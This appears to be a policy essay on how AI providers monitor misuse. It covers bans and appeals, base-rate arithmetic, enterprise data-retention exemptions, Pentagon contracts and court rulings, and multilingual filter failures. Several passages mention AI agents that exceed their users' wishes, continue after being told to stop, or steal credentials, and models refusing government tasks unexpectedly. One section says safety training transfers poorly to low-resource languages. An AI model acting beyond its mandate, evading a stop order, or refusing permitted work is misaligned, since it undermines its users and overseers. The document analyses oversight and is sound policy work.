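A person may read content that the software flags. OpenAI's reviewers include outside contractors, who see only flagged content and keep samples of it for as long as the review lasts. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and its approved reviewers can read it through a process that logs their access.

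The lightest penalty is a warning. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account pass certain thresholds, so a tutoring company could get a warning because of a few students' prompts. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, so the user gets lower-quality answers but keeps the account. The provider can also ban an account or pause an entire organization, which cuts off employees in good standing because of something a colleague may have done.

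Some cases reach the authorities. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. In an emergency, OpenAI may hand over data if it believes this is necessary to prevent a death or serious injury. The request figures exclude any cases in which OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

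Finally, banned users can appeal. Anthropic's form requires them to log in with the banned account, and the company warns that replies are slower than usual. OpenAI takes appeals by email and may reverse its decision. Appeals can fail to correct even ordinary errors. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that people were losing appeals without explanation after a bug had closed their accounts. A reply acknowledged a "known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and told those still locked out to open a support ticket.

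### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026, and the company's earlier reports allow a comparison.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

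Between the first two of these periods, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. The number of bans then rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic published these figures without an explanation. It had widened its description of a ban to include breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions, but it did so by the end of 2025, before the jump. More users, more bulk-created accounts and the identity checks that began in April could all have contributed.

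The share of appeals that succeeded also roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. Either way, the 42,000 reversals are probably a minimum for wrongful bans, since some innocent people never appeal and others lose. The six-month total was very likely below 1.2 million, which is roughly what it would be if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Someone running a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so unappealed bans were probably wrong less often.

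These totals are more than many companies publish, but they don't show who bears the burden, because Anthropic doesn't divide them by country, language or size of customer. Researchers therefore can't check whether the Russian emigrants who complained about losing their accounts were typical, or whether filters that work badly in some languages lead to more bans for people who write in them. They also can't calculate a false-positive rate without knowing how many accounts Anthropic monitored.

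OpenAI publishes less, and its page for the first half of 2026 has no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The figures that European law requires are more detailed, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* limits them to users in the European Union and to services such as ChatGPT, excluding the API. OpenAI sorts its actions by type of violation, means of detection and type of restriction, but it counts warnings as suspensions of service, so readers can't tell how many people lost access.

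### The arithmetic of rare misuse

In the earlier filter example, 2 percent of the messages were harmful and about three in four flags were wrong. Dangerous users are probably much rarer than that. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its monitoring catches 95 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the innocent ones. These rates are invented, but they assume more accurate monitoring than Hu measured.

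| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| All accounts | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

Only one flag in 54 is correct. If m is the share of accounts that are malicious, c the share of those that the monitoring catches and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = (m × c) / (m × c + (1 − m) × f).

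When m is 0.0001, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10,500 for half the flags to be correct.

A provider can reduce wrongful bans by having people check the flags. Checking 50,945 flags at ten minutes each would take four to five full-time reviewers a year, which any large developer can afford. But even if the reviewers caught every malicious account and wrongly banned only 2 percent of the innocent users flagged, they would ban about 1,000 innocent users along with 950 attackers.

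The other remedy is to wait for a pattern. Suppose the provider acts only on accounts that the software flags in two separate weeks, and the chance of a flag is the same each week. It would then catch about 903 attackers and only 250 innocent users, a large improvement. But this calculation treats mistakes as independent, and many aren't. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems, write attack code every week. If 2,000 of the innocent accounts belong to testers whom the software flags nine weeks out of ten, 1,620 of them will have two flags. Waiting for a second flag therefore helps clear people who were flagged by accident, but makes those whose honest work looks like misuse seem more suspicious.

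This example helps explain the scale of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, though it concerns rare and serious misuse, and many of the bans may rest on simple facts such as an account's location. Spending ten minutes reviewing each ban would have taken about 2,000 people working full-time for the six months. Unless reviewers closed accounts in large batches, software must have made most of those decisions with little or no human review.

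### Microsoft's managed customers

A customer who gets too many false alarms might ask the provider to turn the filters off. Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and other developers through its Azure cloud, lets all customers adjust how severe content must be before a filter blocks it. Customers need approval to turn the filters off, even partially, or to change the abuse monitoring. Only customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program can apply, and they must meet further conditions. The criteria for turning off abuse monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models.

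Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes a start-up that could not get Microsoft to modify its filters. The company works with sensitive material, so it expected its prompts to contain discussions that would trigger a filter, and it had already relaxed the filters as far as it could. When one prompt was still blocked, the staff found nothing in it that seemed high-risk. They deleted everything that anyone might misread, but the prompt was blocked again. They then applied to have the filters modified. Microsoft rejected the application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged" and adding that it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer.

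One firm's complaint can't show how often this happens, and Microsoft might have had other doubts about the application. But the written rule has the same effect on every unmanaged customer outside an eligible program. Two companies outside those programs could sell the same product to the same kind of client, and only the one with an account manager could apply. One argument for the rule is that account teams know their customers, and examining thousands of small applicants would cost more than many of them pay. Banks made the same calculation when they closed the accounts of money-transfer firms. Account teams generally serve customers who spend a lot, however, and spending is a poor guide to whether someone would misuse an unfiltered model.

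OpenAI is less explicit about which customers it will consider. Its API customers can apply for zero data retention, under which it doesn't store their prompts and answers in normal operation, or for "modified abuse monitoring", which keeps that content out of the monitoring logs but allows other features to store it. Both need OpenAI's approval, and customers start by contacting the sales team. An approved customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

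A company also needs approval for one of the special monitoring arrangements before OpenAI will store its data in Europe, India, Japan or any other region outside the United States. So a small German firm that wants to keep its records in Europe must get an exemption from ordinary monitoring that an American firm storing its records at home doesn't need.

OpenAI can withdraw an approved customer's exemption for particular models after giving written notice. If it suspects severe risks, its staff may then read flagged content. OpenAI also keeps images that its software identifies as possible child abuse, whatever the customer's arrangement.

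### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic had also offered zero retention to some business customers, though it still kept the classifiers' results on their traffic. In June 2026 it began requiring anyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days, including firms whose contracts promised zero retention. Those firms could keep their old terms if they used only older models.

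The reason, as Houze said, was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent assigned tasks to others and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. A filter that examines each request without keeping a record of it could miss most of that activity.

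Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models and did not want its secret test questions on Anthropic's servers. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". On August 19 OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention on its best models and was testing a different way to look for patterns. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule.

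Anthropic made the change official at the start of September, when it released Fable 5.1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that would store the data with the customer instead. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The groups it consulted included one for security chiefs at banks such as Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. The June rule stayed in force for subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

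Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. This concession is some of the best evidence for the charge that powerful customers escape monitoring. In August Anthropic had called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. A few weeks later it gave up retention for eligible organizations, while a freelancer on a Pro plan remained subject to it. But under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exemption applies only to a customer's own internal business applications, the live classifiers and enforcement keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

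### Monitoring records that the customer holds

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls, such as an Amazon or Google account, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's for customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, reads a rolling window of this traffic.
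3. The software looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for stolen passwords and keys, and for AI agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by breaking into an internal database.
4. When it finds something, it writes a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security staff collect the case, look up the conversation in their own records and decide what to do.

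Employees of Anthropic and the cloud providers can't read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two forms of the company's version, Private Safety Processing. The records are kept either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, where they are encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for people who repeatedly test the safeguards, coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as research, and for agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide on a penalty. Customers can choose to share the conversation if they want to appeal.

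The main difference is who acts on a flag. Anthropic sends flags to the customer, whose "people take it from there". This works well if the culprit is a thief with a stolen password or an employee acting alone, but badly if the misuse is the customer's own policy, because the alert then goes to the people responsible. OpenAI at least learns that something serious has happened, although a label such as "cyberattack, high severity" gives it little way to tell a criminal from a penetration tester.

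*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes a fair objection to both companies' privacy promises. Even if staff can't see a conversation, the provider's software must decrypt it to scan it. When the two companies announced their plans, neither had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for flagging a conversation, and neither had addressed whether a court could demand the records in a lawsuit against the AI company. It is also uncertain how well either system can link the parts of an attack that runs through several customers, since each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys.

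Both systems are now in use, but access is limited. Pogorelec reported on November 25 that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. Customers fill in a form that Anthropic uses to decide whether they are eligible, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing it doesn't guarantee access. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI now offers Private Safety Processing with zero retention to customers who can set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. Consumer plans, including paid ones, aren't eligible.

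As a result, the same wrongful flag can have quite different consequences for different users of Fable 5.2.

| User | Where the conversation is stored | Who can check a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriber | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Start-up on standard API terms | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Bank with temporary zero retention | nowhere after processing | nobody, since only the live verdict remains |
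| Bank with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | the bank's own cloud account | the bank's security staff |

Monitoring software may make as many mistakes about a bank as about a start-up, but the start-up's are harder to correct. A bank employee whose legitimate security test looks like an attack can explain it to a colleague, who can see the whole conversation and probably knows about the test. The start-up has to persuade a stranger at Anthropic, possibly after losing its account.

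### Whether large firms have a better claim

Anthropic gives two reasons for treating these customers differently. Many of them must follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Letting another company hold such data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Many of these customers also have trained staff who already watch for misuse by insiders.

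The argument from confidentiality is sound, but it applies to customers of any size. A lawyer who works alone owes her clients the same secrecy as a 2,000-lawyer firm does, and she probably has more trouble finding the right person at Anthropic. If legal duties were the test, a provider could ask for proof of the duty, such as registration with a bar association, and ignore how much the applicant spends. Some of this already happens in medicine, where both companies sign agreements that allow health organizations to use certain services with patients' data. A test based on legal duties could still leave out ARC Prize, whose need for secrecy was real but did not come from a professional duty to a client.

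Security staff are a better reason to favor large firms. Someone has to read the Safety Cases and respond promptly to alerts, such as one about a stolen password, and a provider that hands over this work is entitled to know that the customer will do it. But a small company could hire an outside security firm, as many already do for their networks, so the sensible condition would be to require a named person who will answer alerts within a certain time.

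Under the capacity standard, a customer's large size is also a reason to monitor it at least as closely as a small one. An attacker who steals credentials from a company with 50,000 employees can hide among far more legitimate traffic than one who steals them from a company with five. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arguably provides this level of monitoring. The provider's staff don't review the customer's traffic and the provider doesn't store it, but software still reads all of it, and the customer gains a warning system that an individual subscriber lacks. Microsoft's managed customers, by contrast, can apply to turn abuse monitoring off.

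Anthropic says it wants to make its system broadly available, and it lets some products built on Claude extend zero retention to their own business customers. A small law firm might get the same protection by buying an AI legal assistant from a company that has negotiated it. Whether this happens widely will be a better measure of the arrangement's fairness than the fact that it began with the biggest banks.

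### Leaving the monitored system

Criminals have less need to negotiate for reduced monitoring. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, and security professionals originally built such tools to test defenses. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

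An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine avoids all misuse monitoring. If he rents a machine, the provider normally sees only his name and his bill.

Resold access evades monitoring in a different way, because the developer still sees the traffic but attributes it to the wrong person. The account may belong to a company whose credentials were stolen, or to a reseller who mixes requests from many strangers. If monitoring detects the misuse, the developer bans that account. The attacker then buys another one, while a company whose key was stolen has to appeal the ban. Alerts about stolen credentials are most useful in these cases, and customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get them directly.

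When malicious users leave, monitoring also catches fewer attackers without becoming less of a burden on honest users. If half of the 1,000 malicious users in the earlier example moved to open models, monitoring would catch 475 attackers instead of 950 but would still flag nearly 50,000 innocent accounts. Only one flag in 106 would be correct.

Monitoring still has some value if it forces attackers onto less capable models. The British agency described the current attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. It had seen no new kinds of weakness being exploited, and thought ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. It did not estimate how many attackers used open models, used resold access, or opened an account and got past the filters. The case for heavy monitoring of hosted models depends a good deal on those proportions.

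Honest users can also leave monitored services. The start-up that Microsoft refused could run an open-weight model with no filter except its own, and its clients' sensitive material would never reach a model developer. But it would have to rent or buy the machines, keep them secure, and do without models offered only as hosted services.

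## Government and military customers

A government agency can ask the developer to change its rules, whereas the start-up that Microsoft turned down could only get different rules by running a model itself. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic can agree special terms with "certain governmental customers", suited to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Businesses and researchers can apply for looser filters in a few fields, but under the policy only governments can get a change in what they may use Claude for.

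The ordinary rules forbid much of what armies and intelligence agencies do. Customers may not use Claude to design weapons, select targets, manage a battlefield or track people without their consent. An army that followed these rules could use Claude for work such as payroll and supplies, but for almost nothing in combat.

Anthropic described an early set of exceptions when it offered two Claude 3 models to American intelligence agencies through Amazon. Selected agencies could use them for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or getting early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

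By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought. The company's own pages don't identify the agencies with exceptions or give the wording of their contracts. Other details became available only after The Intercept, a news site, sued the government for records about four AI companies, which Biddle (2026) draws on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. From the same litigation, Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This request doesn't establish what OpenAI delivered.

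### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Claude was at first the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Miami Herald. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract that includes AI services.

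Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. On weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might have a model combine legally obtained location records, social media posts and court files on millions of people. A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough for a weapon. It may also notice a gap in surveillance law before Congress does, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance the law should allow.

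On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to the military, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implies that it is essential.

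Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a draft contract.

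The dispute also burdened people who had no part in it. The Treasury, the State Department and Veterans Affairs began ending their use of Claude within days. Under Hegseth's announcement, a small company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to write its invoices would have had to give up either the army's business or Claude. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

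### Two rulings on the designation

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. (The June export order on its newest models was a separate dispute.)

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law, written mainly with foreign attackers in mind, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. She struck down that designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

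Much of Lin's ruling depends on how the military version of Claude works. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. The government first claimed that Anthropic might have a back door, but later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that officials had kept working with Anthropic even though they portrayed it as a possible saboteur. She cited April news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

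The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The law in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in a military operation then under way. Reuters quotes his concern about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term.

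The two courts were partly describing different things. Anthropic can't switch off a model that the Pentagon already has. But before delivering a model, it can train it to refuse certain tasks, and testing may not find every refusal, so Katsas has a point. Still, the examples in Lin's ruling are weak evidence of a threat to soldiers. One concerns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a contractor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop Claude's use.

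Any AI model might refuse a task unexpectedly, so this risk alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one developer. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could together justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Only the distrust was specific to Anthropic, and Lin thought it came mostly from the company's public criticism.

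The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and excluding it from defense work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the classified part of the move was nearly complete. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own statements show that Congress had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since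 2018.

### OpenAI's published terms

Other companies accepted the Pentagon's standard. By May 1, the Pentagon had agreements for classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military's generative AI portal at the end of August.

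OpenAI reached its agreement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. It published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

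The contract allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three limits of its own, but the contract's wording is narrower than the announcement.

| Limit as OpenAI states it | What the published contract rules out |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | directing them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
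| No high-stakes automated decisions | making such decisions where the same authorities require a human's approval |

The second and third limits add little to existing rules. If the law and Pentagon policy don't require human control of a particular weapon, the contract doesn't either. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a human decision before every strike. OpenAI says the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later wouldn't loosen the contract's limits. But the published wording gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, only in the passage on testing. The phrase "Department policy" has no date, and a Pentagon lawyer could read it as whatever policy is in force.

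On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance limit by adding that it covers personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new contract to use OpenAI's services. But the limit applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that an agency collects while watching foreigners.

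OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on "edge" devices such as the computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. It does prevent the model from running on a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio. The argument is less convincing for a drone with a steady connection, or for a cloud model that selects targets for other software to attack. OpenAI also keeps its own safety systems running and can update its classifiers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government.

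### Who can see, interpret and stop

To enforce a limit on use, someone has to see what the customer is doing, decide whether it breaks the rule, and stop it if it does. Anthropic can do all three with individual subscribers, though large businesses can negotiate limits on how much of their use it sees. These powers are divided differently when the customer is the military.

| Power | Claude, individual subscriber | Claude at the Pentagon, before the ban | OpenAI's models at the Pentagon |
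|---|---|---|---|
| See the use | Anthropic | the Pentagon alone | the Pentagon, and OpenAI through its classifiers and cleared staff |
| Interpret the rule | Anthropic | both sides, with no agreed referee | mostly the Pentagon at first, since the limits refer to law and its own policy |
| Stop the service | Anthropic, at once | the Pentagon; Anthropic could only train in refusals beforehand or withhold later models | the Pentagon; OpenAI through its safety systems, or by ending the contract after a breach |

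On paper, OpenAI has more technical control over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic ever had. Anthropic's military version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring system can't block anything. Anthropic's two restrictions depended on the Pentagon honoring them.

This makes the official reason for excluding Anthropic harder to accept. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is true, but it applies at least as well to a company that runs the model in the cloud and can update the filters during a war. The Pentagon apparently accepted this risk from OpenAI. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI agreed to let existing law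 and policy define the limits, while Anthropic insisted on two limits it had written itself.

OpenAI's powers may also be weaker than they look. The published terms don't specify how much classified traffic its staff may read, or whether its filters may block an urgent request over an officer's objection. To end the contract, OpenAI would have to accuse the Pentagon of breaking it, a few months after the Pentagon blacklisted another supplier. For most of the other companies, the public doesn't know who holds any of these powers.

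### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is about accountability rather than sabotage. Voters can remove a president, Congress controls the military's budget, and courts can stop illegal orders, but nobody elected Amodei. If a private company that supplies an essential tool could forbid lawful operations, it would be setting part of the country's defense policy. Another company might object for worse reasons. For example, a developer with large sales in China might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies.

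But refusing to sell something for a particular use is a veto only if the buyer can't get it elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. The government's argument was strongest while Claude was the only model on classified networks, and became much weaker once eight companies had agreements. The argument could justify choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify telling a boot manufacturer to stop using Claude.

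Competition also limits what a company's refusal can achieve. A contractual ban on mass surveillance protects the public only if every supplier insists on it, and most have accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic may well be right about both dangers, but its contract could only have been a temporary substitute for a law.

Government and military customers need some check more than almost any other customer. Someone who asks Claude to help track a former girlfriend can harm one person, while an agency with phone records and a capable model could track millions. If scrutiny should rise with the capacity to do harm, the Pentagon should face the most. In practice, Anthropic's reviewers could read a freelancer's flagged conversation but none of the Pentagon's prompts. Because there are good reasons to keep a company's staff away from military secrets, the scrutiny has to come from people with security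 clearances who don't work for the officials using the model.

### Oversight of classified use

American law provides several such overseers, though it created most of them long before anyone used a language model for intelligence work.

- **Congress.** Intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The Pentagon must also notify the defense committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves.
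- **Inspectors general.** The Pentagon's inspector general can audit classified programs. The defense secretary can block an audit that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, but Congress must then be told.
- **The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.** Its judges meet in secret and approve wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States. They don't generally rule on data that agencies buy from brokers, or on a model's analysis of data that the government already holds.
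- **The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.** This small independent agency reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified material.

The president can weaken some of these overseers. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. He also removed three members of the privacy board, which left it without the quorum it needed to act officially. Congress is harder to weaken, but its committees mostly learn about programs rather than individual uses, and members often can't discuss what they learn in public.

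Ordinary courts can help only people who can show an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human-rights workers because they could not prove that the government was going to intercept their communications. Anthropic could show an injury because the president had announced its punishment on social media. An American named on a secret list compiled by a model would probably never find out, and so could not show one.

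The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes from its rules, including those for high-risk AI.

None of these American bodies has a specific legal duty to check how agencies use language models. But the Pentagon's version of Claude was already recording a risk score for each prompt. An inspector general could examine the highest-scoring prompts and report serious abuses to Congress without giving any company a say over military operations.

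## Safety filters across languages and dialects

The risk scores in the Pentagon's version of Claude could help an inspector general only if the scoring software interpreted the prompts correctly, and most safety filters work best in English. In other languages, a filter may block harmless speech, miss harm, or both. It might stop a farmer from getting advice in Hausa on storing pesticide safely, but let a swindler get a fluent Hausa message to trick her with.

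*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) attributes both failures to filters judging a message by its wording rather than by what it does. A filter learns from labelled examples, most of them in English. Where it has few examples, it relies on crude signs such as a swear word, the name of an ethnic group or an unfamiliar script. It therefore flags harmless messages that contain those signs and misses harmful ones that don't. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" contains no alarming word, and it might come from a brother planning a surprise present or from a stranger grooming a child.

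Uneven training data can directly cause a safety filter to flag harmless text in some languages. Astroware AI at first translated only the harmful half of the English training examples for its open guard model, HaloGuard. According to the company's technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the early model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

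Chat models have a similar problem because they learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly from training in English. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), concludes that this training doesn't carry over reliably to low-resource languages, those with little text to learn from. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier research in which safety training cut harmful answers by about 45 percent in well-resourced languages but only 20 percent in low-resource ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looks for the reason inside the models and reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produced less than 10 percent of the internal signal that goes with refusal in English, although the models seemed to understand the prompts. This suggests that a model can understand a language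 without being safe in it, though a weak signal doesn't prove that the model would have answered.

### One cut-off, two languages

In this hypothetical example, a filter scores every message from 0 to 100 and blocks any that scores 50 or more. Its operator tests it on 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages in each of two languages, A and B. The filter had plenty of training data in A but little in B.

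| Score | A, harmless | A, harmful | B, harmless | B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 80 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 25–49 | 15 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 50–74 | 4 | 20 | 28 | 45 |
| 75–100 | 1 | 75 | 7 | 30 |

In language A the filter blocks 5 harmless messages and misses 5 harmful ones. In language B it blocks 35 and misses 25, so B's speakers get more wrongful blocks and less protection from the same software at the same setting.

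Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this. If the operator raises it to 75 for language B, the filter blocks only 7 harmless messages but misses 70 harmful ones. At 25, it misses only 5 harmful messages but blocks 75 harmless ones. The scores of harmless and harmful messages overlap too much in B for any cut-off to separate them well. A standard measure of this overlap is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.98 in language A and 0.74 in language B, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

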